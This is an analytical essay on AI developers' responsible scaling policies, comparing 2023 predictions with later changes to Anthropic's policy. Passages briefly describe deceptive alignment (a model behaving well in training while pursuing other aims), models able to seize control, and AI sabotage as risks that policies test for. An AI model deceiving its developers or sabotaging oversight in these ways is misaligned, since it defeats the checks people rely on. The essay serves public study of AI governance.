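# Responsible scaling policies: binding constraints or safety-washing? The 2023 predictions and the record to 2026

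## What is a responsible scaling policy, and what would make one binding?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI developer states how dangerous its models can become before its current protections are inadequate, and what it will do if better ones are not ready in time. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The policies address catastrophic dangers, for which Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage when it published the first such policy. Other developers have since published similar documents under other names, and the general term is "safety framework". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities,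 listed twelve companies with one. California and the European Union now have rules on what these frameworks must contain. People still dispute whether the frameworks constrain the companies or mainly reassure the public, partly because they use the word "binding" to mean several different things.

The non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. That July, seven AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more followed in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarises these as general duties to make products safe before release, secure the models and earn public trust. ARC Evals wanted something more specific, and was already advising several parties on it when Anthropic released its policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, ARC Evals explained the general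 concept in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, crediting the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework.

### The if-then commitment

The core of an RSP is an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky gives roughly this formula in the Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The conditional form is attractive because people who disagree about AI can accept the same text. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards to be required by then, while someone who thinks such models are decades away, or impossible, expects to pay only for some testing.

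The "if" must be defined precisely enough that a developer cannot later argue that it hasn't been met. Karnofsky's example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to a malicious person with a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. With the model's help, that person would have a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon that kills on a catastrophic scale. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Karnofsky calls the ability itself a tripwire.

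Developers use capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test whether the model could do a dangerous task if it tried. The ideal test would give the model to a group of novices, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that test. Most developers run tests that are strictly easier than the real task, such as written questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when the tests suggest that the threshold is near, before anyone can show that the model has passed it.

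Inconclusive tests have turned out to be a weakness of these policies. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the same tests do not establish that the risk is high. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases. But when tests cannot show whether a commitment's condition has been met, the developer decides, so the strength of the commitment depends on the developer's own judgement.

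### METR's five components and the bioweapons example

METR wanted every RSP to cover five things:

- Limits: which observations about a model's dangerous abilities would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be.
- Protections: which of the developer's present safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
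- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model goes past the limits and the protections cannot improve quickly, and how it will treat the dangerous model in the meantime.
- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it carries out the policy, how others can verify this or notice a failure, and how it avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

A framework can have some of these elements without the others. In its 2025 comparison, METR found accountability provisions of some kind in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. A framework without limits or a response can describe careful work without obliging anyone to stop.

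In 2023, METR used biological weapons as an example. It observed that a person with enough expertise could probably already build a dangerous pathogen, and that the scarcity of such expertise is part of what protects everyone else. A large language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail would remove some of that protection. In an RSP, the developer would commit to testing for this capability.

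If the tests find that a model could help with bioweapons, METR calls for two safeguards. Safeguard (a) is that nobody, inside or outside the company, can get the model to provide that help. The developer might achieve this by restricting access, monitoring users, or training the model to refuse with very high reliability. Safeguard (b) is information security strong enough that malicious actors cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or otherwise get around the restrictions. The developer needs (b) even if (a) is perfect, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

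Without (a), the developer must not deploy the model, even for use by its own staff. Without (b), it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with this capability until its security is good enough. With both in place, it may deploy the model and continue development, which matters because the same knowledge of biology is useful for medical research.

If (b) is missing, the dangerous model already exists and the company can guard it only with security it knows is inadequate. Under Karnofsky's stricter version, a developer that cannot meet the security condition should not even store such a model, which in practice means pausing while the warning signs are still early. In both versions, the example works only if the company runs the evaluations during development, because a test the week before launch can protect the public from a failure of (a) but comes too late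 for (b).

METR also considered capabilities that no current safeguard could handle, such as the potential to cause human extinction. In those cases, an RSP might commit the developer to pausing indefinitely.

### Safety levels and escape clauses

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow for handling dangerous pathogens. An ASL is strictly a set of safeguards, although people also call a model that needs the ASL-3 safeguards "an ASL-3 model". ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to add much danger. ASL-3 applies when a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level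 autonomous abilities. Each level has measures for storing the model and for deploying it, which correspond to METR's (b) and (a) respectively.

Anthropic itself pointed out that the analogy with biosafety is limited, because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs deal with systems that nobody has built. In 2023 the company therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to set out that level and its commitments before training an ASL-3 model.

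An escape clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when competitors do not match them. Developers include one because the world may end up no safer if cautious developers stop and reckless ones carry on. These clauses vary widely in how much they excuse. METR's suggested version applies only if the developer believes that the risk from others' continued scaling is unacceptably high and has exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy reserved loosening for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state heading for imminent global catastrophe. The sample wording in Karnofsky's primer is much broader and would release a developer whenever someone outside the commitments is close to building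 a more capable model. That condition could hold most of the time in an industry where several companies keep overtaking one another.

### Four senses of "binding"

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Four things could hold a company to such requirements: its internal procedures, the consequences of breaking a public promise, a law requiring it to follow its own policy, and a law requiring it to meet a standard written by someone else.

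Anthropic calls the internal mechanism a forcing function. Staff treat a safeguard as a condition of launch, so the people who want to ship the model have a reason to get the safeguard built. Anthropic says this worked. To meet its ASL-3 deployment standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. But this is the company's account of its own motives, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. Better evidence would be a launch delayed because a safeguard was not ready, budgets drawn up around the policy, or former employees who describe losing an argument because of it. The 2023 policy provided for some of this, with an officer who reports deficiencies to the board every quarter and a commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. If a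 company relaxes a requirement shortly before a model would have failed it, the forcing function has probably failed.

A public promise binds a company to the extent that others will make breaking it hurt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls the promise to pause perhaps their most notable part. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race with evolutionary game theory and finds that voluntary pledges lead to socially beneficial outcomes in a short-term race when peers or an institution punish those who break them. The model uses idealised players and builds the punishment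 into the pledge. For an RSP, the punishment would have to come from employees who resign, customers who leave, or officials and rivals who stop trusting the company.

To judge whether a policy is binding in this sense, we need to know whether outsiders can detect a breach and whether a detected breach has consequences for the company. The 2025 study of the White House commitments shows that outsiders can at least grade companies against their public promises. Compliance with RSPs is harder to grade because much of the relevant conduct happens out of sight, and the public often depends on the company's own disclosures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on what is now its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It then lengthened the interval between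 evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be right, but the change also shows that a company that can rewrite its promise seldom needs to break it, so the consequences of revising the policy matter at least as much as the consequences of violating it.

The law can remove part of that freedom. California's SB 53 provides that a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer still chooses most of its commitments, but once it has published them, it has a legal duty to follow them. An investigation or penalty for departing from the published text would show that this duty binds, as would a company changing its conduct because it fears one. But the duty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the text vague, so a framework could become more legally binding while requiring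 less of the company.

Only a standard set by others deals with that problem. Karnofsky had such a standard in mind when he argued that regulation should be stricter than anything developers would choose for themselves. The clearest evidence of one would be a regulator requiring more of a company that had fully followed its own framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly meets this standard. Its Measure 4.1 calls on signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The code therefore sets the form of the thresholds, but each developer still decides where they lie.

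### Safety-washing

Safety-washing is presenting an activity as safer than it is through commitments that change little. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, which it illustrates with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and many millions to advertise. *Beware safety-washing* (2023) lists typical signs, including a safety team that the company publicizes but gives little power, and warns that a company that gets credit for safety with little effort loses its incentive to make real improvements. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for companies that misrepresent ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

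A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* fairly objected that anyone can measure an oil company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI company is approaching safety correctly. People can therefore use the label "safety-washing" to attack those with a different approach. The objection is weaker for an RSP, because the developer has written down its own standard. One can ask whether the policy ever changed a decision about training, security or release, whether the developer moved thresholds when models came near them, and whether it kept citing the policy as a reason for trust after weakening it.

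A policy can be safety-washing even if the company means well and the policy does some good. Scholl thinks that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Washing is a gap between claim and effect, so a company can reduce it by doing more or by claiming less. Anthropic describes the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2026, as a voluntary framework and calls the accompanying safety goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Such a policy is a weaker constraint than a promise to pause, but it is also harder to call safety-washing because it claims less.

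## What did supporters and critics predict in 2023?

Most of the argument over responsible scaling policies took place between Anthropic's announcement in September 2023 and the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Many people on both sides thought advanced AI might kill everyone. They argued mainly in essays and comment threads on two connected internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of what they wrote was about what companies and governments would do next, so readers can check it against later events.

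### From company promises to law

In late September 2023, METR described a sequence of events that it thought "realistic to hope" for. By "a few months from now", or roughly the start of 2024, more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong initial policy. Outsiders would then compare the policies and look for weaknesses, developers would get practice at running the tests and keeping their protections up to date, and the policies would improve as a result. Later, at a date METR didn't specify, more than one developer would have a strong policy and real experience following it. Regulators could then borrow the methods and hire the people who had used them.

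METR expected outsiders to demand more than developers had imposed on themselves. It worried that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was so new that researchers might not be able to build tests that gave reliable early warnings without constant false alarms. It also worried that RSPs might just let less cautious developers take the lead, which was the reason for the escape clause.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023) described how company promises might lead to a legal block on scaling. Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, presented this as one way things could go well and said he did not necessarily expect it to happen by default.

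In this account, AI companies first adopt RSPs voluntarily. While models are weak, the companies can rely almost entirely on capability evaluations, because a model that could not seize control even if it tried is safe in that respect. Governments then see RSPs in use and base "hard regulation" on them.

Eventually models become so capable that a company can no longer argue they are safe because they are too weak to do serious harm. It then needs evidence about what a model would try to do, and in 2023 nobody knew how to get such evidence reliably. Hubinger wanted every policy to admit this and leave an explicit gap. He hoped researchers would later fill it with tests of whether the developer understands the model's internal workings well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Governments would then require these tests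 by law, and a company that could not pass would have to stop scaling and move its resources into research on how its models work.

Hubinger had several reasons for starting with companies. He had seen more progress there than with governments. He also thought governments were good at dealing with industries where 80 percent has committed to a safety standard and the other 20 percent is going ahead without it, because the solution is obvious. He expected early successes to give advocates more influence in the next round. And he thought companies would accept the strictest conditions more easily now, while those conditions applied only to future models, because people give up potential value more readily than value they already have. But once a powerful model exists, its value is no longer just potential, which gives the company a reason to back out that it didn't have when it made the promise.

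He acknowledged that the plan could fail in several ways. Only Anthropic had published a policy, although he had heard positive signals from other companies. Companies that followed might commit to the wrong things, such as weak tests with no outside auditor. Governments might not make the policies mandatory for everyone. He worried most that governments might never adopt the later tests of understanding.

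He worried less about which dangerous abilities the companies tested first, because he expected most of these abilities to increase together. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* objected that they would stop doing so once companies were trying to pass the tests. Companies would suppress the tested abilities, and the results would then be less informative about the others.

Paul Christiano, who had done much of the design work on RSPs, thought that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made protections more urgent and a pause more likely if those protections were late. He thought a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. He also thought it well over 90 percent likely that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

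Christiano also expected RSPs to make regulation easier, because lawmakers would be able to see what companies already did, and a precaution that a leading company had accepted would look less extreme. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. He also wanted Anthropic to improve its policy with tests more clearly related to risk, proper security audits, a fuller definition of ASL-4, and independent oversight of changes to the policy. At the time, Anthropic only had to publish changes and get its own board's approval.

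Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, supported RSPs although he would have preferred something much stricter. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world, or something broadly similar, at 10 to 90 percent if developers built AI capable of this relatively soon and on roughly the current path. If it were up to him, the world would immediately pause AI development, including production of the most useful chips. But he did not expect that to happen, and he feared some of the measures advocates might get instead. Under a temporary ban on large training runs, for example, companies could still accumulate chips and improve their algorithms, and progress after the ban might be much faster than if nobody had paused.

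He thought RSPs could attract even people who considered these dangers far-fetched, and he expected this broader consensus to make well-designed regulation easier to get. He also considered the danger that governments would treat the companies' policies as sufficient. He reasoned that if stricter rules had strong political support, the companies' policies would serve as a minimum, and if they lacked that support, having conditional pauses in industry standards at all would be a major benefit. This reasoning works only if RSPs do not themselves weaken support for stricter rules, and the critics thought they would.

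### What the critics expected to go wrong

Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards with risk managers from other industries, wrote the most detailed criticism. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) compared METR's principles with ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management. The usual procedure is to decide how much risk is acceptable, search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and reduce the risks until they fall within the limit. An RSP names capabilities that would be alarming, but it sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe and doesn't estimate that probability while capabilities remain below the threshold.

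One of his examples was a sentence in Anthropic's policy that called an ASL-3 model "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" by itself. The risk is very different if "unlikely" means one chance in ten rather than one in a thousand, and if a model did persist, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. He had a similar complaint about a threshold that METR had suggested for biological weapons, which a model would cross if it made most people with any life sciences degree about as effective as specialists with PhDs. Without a stated limit on the risk itself, there is no way to tell whether it would be acceptable for a model to do this for only 10 percent of them.

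It is hard to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Campos replied that the nuclear industry had faced much the same problem in the 1970s, and that the American regulator now requires reactor designs to meet a calculated core damage rate of one in 10,000 years. But he acknowledged that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model. He had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some of their answers were above 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. These informal guesses from unnamed acquaintances are poor evidence of the actual risk, but they do show how broadly a company could interpret a word like "unlikely".

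Campos called METR's version of the escape clause a "white knight clause", because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is good and its competitors are bad. Every company can make that argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they are preventing a concentration of power. Campos doubted that having to tell the state authorities would deter anyone, because the clause would matter only if the state had already failed to act. He concluded that the clause was "effectively killing commitments". He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it, so his criticism applied more to METR's proposal than to Anthropic's policy, the only one that then existed.

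He also disputed the idea that a weak first version was acceptable because the companies would raise their ambition over time. He asked for an example, from any field, of standards rising that much within five years. Aviation standards had, but over decades and after many crashes. He wanted supporters to say so if they were counting on accidents to drive the improvement, or on dangerous AI being a long way off.

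Campos therefore expected the companies to push hard for a weak version of RSPs as public policy. The companies would argue that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation or lose an international race. He thought lawmakers would struggle to tell the weak version from a strong one, since the difference lies in technical details and the policies contain no figures for risk. They would probably choose the weak one because it would seem to offer safety without sacrificing progress. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and state in them that governments should not adopt them as law.

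Akash Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, made the case to readers outside the forums. He accepted voluntary commitments by companies but objected to using them as a reason to keep governments out. He also argued that the plan depended on tests that did not exist, because nobody had a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable ways to measure them.

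Wasil then described how competition would lead companies to break their promises. In his example, company A finds a dangerous capability and needs two years to learn how to control it, but company B is only two months behind, so company A feels pressure to violate its policy and scale up anyway. Wasil wrote of these promises that companies "even admit that they will break them", which overstates the escape clauses, since METR and Anthropic had both reserved them for exceptional circumstances. But even without an escape clause, a company under that much pressure could reinterpret its test results or rewrite its policy.

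The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less hostile. In *On the UK Summit* (2023), he called it "an excellent development" that the British government had got the large AI companies to submit safety policies. In a later review of those policies, he praised Anthropic for accepting real costs, particularly its promise to budget for a pause, and for the detail of its conditions for deployment. He found that OpenAI's document had good principles but committed the company to nothing, and that Google DeepMind's had little concrete content. He thought Meta had no intention of acting responsibly, because it would not promise to withhold the weights of even a very capable model.

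Mowshowitz compared the unfinished parts of Anthropic's policy to IOUs. The largest was the missing definition of ASL-4, and he thought the company should have written at least a provisional one immediately. He said that until the companies filled such gaps, their statements were ultimately only talk. He assessed the policy as if he did not trust the people who wrote it, because others might copy it and anyone who used it would be under great pressure.

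Several critics, including Mowshowitz, also doubted that Anthropic had promised a meaningful pause. Before going beyond its ASL-3 tests, the company had to improve its security and publish a definition of ASL-4, and it could do both whenever it chose. Defenders replied that a conditional pause is meant to work this way, because a company that prepares in time never needs to stop. A prediction market at the time gave a 35 percent chance that the security commitments would make Anthropic pause for at least a month, which led at least one critic to think the commitments might be firmer than they looked. The absence of a pause proves little by itself, because the company may have prepared in time or may have set a standard it was always going to meet.

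On 21 October, before the Bletchley summit, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in the newspaper article *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* that Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, thought heads of government were about to agree to a style of regulation that would let companies keep developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked. A new campaign group, Control AI, tried to stop the summit from endorsing RSPs. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group claims that it reversed a planned endorsement and ensured that the summit's communiqué did not support scaling policies. This is the group's own account, and the governments may have had other reasons.

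### Would weak early rules help or hinder better ones?

The two sides agreed that voluntary promises were not enough, although METR said so less clearly at first. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* (2023), a forum copy of METR's original announcement, called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. It mentioned regulation as a possible later development.

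On 26 October, METR edited the page after readers complained that it might seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. The new version said that voluntary commitments would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and that METR did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR also replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal". The original said that adopting an RSP should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer will recognise when scaling has become too dangerous, while the edited version said it should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so. Critics had said that the publicity oversold the policies, and METR's changes suggest that it accepted at least part of the complaint.

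Christiano likewise did not think voluntary RSPs could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be poor, and the public should demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves. Karnofsky also thought regulation was necessary. When a reader worried that RSPs would look adequate to governments without being adequate, Hubinger replied in the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right* that he "definitely" shared the worry. Campos and Wasil both accepted that voluntary safety commitments by companies could be useful if nobody presented them as sufficient.

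The tone of Anthropic's statements also mattered to critics. On a podcast on 6 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an indefinite or fixed pause as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and said that it "doesn't make much sense to me". At Bletchley a few weeks later, he said that his company intended RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute. He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries improved on each other's versions. Mowshowitz welcomed the speech, and thought that Anthropic would have faced much less opposition if it had always talked this way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

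Hubinger replied to Campos on 26 October that he found the essay frustrating because nearly all of it argued that existing RSPs were insufficient, which he accepted. He thought the important question was what would happen if governments wrote such policies into law early, which Campos had covered in one short paragraph. Hubinger believed that early rules make better ones easier to pass later, and he expected legislators to have many opportunities to return to the subject as AI became more important to the economy. He thought Campos could disagree only by assuming that dangerous AI would arrive extremely soon.

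Campos had argued that there was very little time to update regulations before the risks rose. Wasil thought that a weak proposal could use up a limited period of political attention or fix the wrong principle in law, which would be a reason to disagree with Hubinger even if timelines were longer. Legislators who believe they have dealt with a problem may not come back to it, even if they have years to do so. Nobody can observe what they would have done without RSPs, but it is possible to check whether governments that adopted rules based on RSPs later made them stricter.

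Wasil was worried about the burden of proof. Under an RSP, a developer may continue until its tests show signs of danger, whereas in other hazardous industries a company normally has to show that its product is safe before it can proceed. One defender of RSPs was inclined to agree that developers should have to show that scaling is safe, but hesitated because the evidence might have to come from the models that such a rule would forbid. Hubinger's plan would shift the burden to developers once models become capable of taking control. Whether that is soon enough depends on how dangerous the models are before then. A commenter on his post thought RSPs relied on the assumptions that near-term scaling carries a trivial risk of extinction, and that models will spend a substantial period capable enough to trigger the tests but not yet capable enough to kill everyone.

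Hubinger also told advocates of a pause to decide what should end it and to get that condition written into RSPs. He thought a demand was unlikely to achieve much if companies and governments could not act on it. One reader answered that development should resume when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, and that this condition had to stay vague because the science was still too vague for anyone to turn it into a test.

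### A review from early 2025

In early 2025, a reviewer reassessed Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right* in its discussion thread on LessWrong, which asks users to review old posts. The reviewer found the essay mostly reasonable in retrospect but objected to the title. They thought RSPs enforced through international regulation might be pauses done right, but voluntary ones were not, because companies were unlikely to stop unilaterally until they had reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. Hubinger replied that government regulation was the second step of his plan and that he had emphasised it about as strongly as he could. The reviewer agreed that the text did so, but thought the title suggested something else.

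The reviewer also thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. They saw no likely path to 80 percent of companies having a reasonable policy if powerful AI came soon, and even Anthropic had not added requirements for ASL-4. In the United States, the political climate made durable regulation doubtful even if most companies had good policies. The EU's AI Act was the closest thing to durable regulation, but the reviewer was unsure it would last, given the EU's limited leverage over technology companies. The reviewer still considered voluntary RSPs useful if a company was transparent about when it would proceed without reasonable safety. This was one reader's opinion, written before California passed SB 53 and the EU published its code of practice.

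### Eight predictions

The table restates the main claims of 2023 so that they can be checked against events. It separates a policy's quality from its ambition because a company can write clearer tests and better procedures while also deciding to accept more risk. The five years Campos allowed for ambition to rise end in autumn 2028, so any verdict on that prediction before then is provisional.

| No. | Prediction | Who made it | What would settle it |
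|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other developers adopt RSPs. | METR, Hubinger | More than one developer has a policy with capability thresholds and a commitment to stop by early 2024, and most leading developers have one later. |
| 2 | The policies improve with practice and outside criticism. | METR, Christiano | Later versions have better tests and independent checks, and developers define the higher safety levels before they need them. |
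| 3 | Developers build safeguards sooner, and scaling sometimes waits for them. | Christiano, Hubinger | A developer holds back training or release until a required safeguard is ready, or good evidence links an earlier safeguard to the policy. |
| 4 | Governments build on the policies. | METR, Hubinger, Christiano, Karnofsky | A law obliges leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and lets a regulator stop those whose safeguards fall short. |
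| 5 | Escape clauses and competition undo the promises. | Campos, Wasil | A developer proceeds without a promised safeguard, or removes the promise, and gives competitors as the reason. |
| 6 | Vague thresholds prevent accountability. | Campos | Outsiders with the published policy and test results cannot establish whether a model crossed a threshold, and the developer's own reading prevails. |
| 7 | Ambition does not rise. | Campos | By autumn 2028, the policies accept as much risk as the first versions did, or more. |
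| 8 | The weak version becomes law. | Campos | Legislators let developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, require little beyond what the companies had already promised, and do not return to strengthen the rules. |

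## Did Anthropic's policy become stricter or looser?

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the policy came to require less restraint from the company but more disclosure. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, made some thresholds harder to reach, and turned its strongest planned security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also began to publish far more about the risks of its models and gave outsiders more chances to check its reasoning.

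The table compares each version with the one before it, starting from the original of 19 September 2023. Much of it comes from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For version 3.0, the largest rewrite, the log only refers to a blog post, so readers have to compare the texts to find the changes.

| Version | What became tighter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
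| 2.0 (15 October 2024) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; more internal critique and outside advice | Wider escape clause; general requirements replace fixed tests and detailed safeguards; six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
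| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Nothing | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, outside review in some cases | No more promise to pause; strongest security standard becomes a recommendation; lower threshold for AI research disappears |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers explicitly counts as reaching the AI research threshold | Doubling researchers' productivity explicitly does not |
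| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | Anthropic's oversight trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons covers less extreme disasters | A model must replace rare experts to reach that threshold |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a Risk Report | AI research threshold becomes harder to reach; fewer employees are sure to see unredacted reports |

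Counting the entries would be misleading, because the promise to pause was worth more than most of the others combined.

### From fixed tests to arguments

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It also set aside 1 percent of computing power for drawing out a model's best performance, and aimed to test models early enough that they would need sixfold further scaling to become dangerous. Version 2.0 replaced these rules with a requirement to make the case that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that nobody yet knew how large the margin should be.

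The new duty is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now has to argue that a model is far from dangerous. Previously, a model was cleared if it did badly on a list of tests. The change partly meets the demand of critics in 2023 that developers carry the burden of proof. But Anthropic decides whether its own argument is good enough, and outsiders can catch a company skipping a listed test much more easily than they can prove that an argument is weak.

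Anthropic treated safeguards the same way. In version 2.0, it replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with the results those measures had to achieve. In version 3.0, it stopped listing measures for future safety levels, calling such lists "overly rigid".

Anthropic dropped the definition of ASL-4, which Mowshowitz had called an IOU, in two steps. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, and people later disputed whether it had kept that promise. In version 2.1 it replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 3.0 contains no ASL-4 standards. Anthropic had never clearly defined them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

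### The promise to pause and the escape clause

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open with this promise in identical words.

Anthropic widened the exception to its promise long before it dropped the promise. The first version of the policy allowed the exception only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless bad actor. In the second version, as Williams and Freund show, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

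The clause now applied to an ordinary competitor with a capable model and weaker safeguards, whereas before, the other developer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster. In 2023, Campos had acknowledged that Anthropic's clause was milder than the one METR proposed, but that was hardly true after October 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then removed the promise itself, on the grounds that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. Its introduction describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce risk whatever other developers did, but omits the footnote that had made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

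Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, in practice those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

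Neither promise binds Anthropic if even one careless competitor is close to the frontier, which is the situation Wasil described in 2023. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

In such a race, the old footnote and the new appendix could lead to the same decision. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards, which it could lower because of a competitor. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Doubt about what competitors are doing therefore now favours the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

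In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might pause even where the appendix does not require it to. This creates no obligation, since it only states that the company may pause, which it was always free to do.

### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Version 3.0 has a table listing two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first is Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and the second is what it thinks all frontier developers should do.

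| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
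| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
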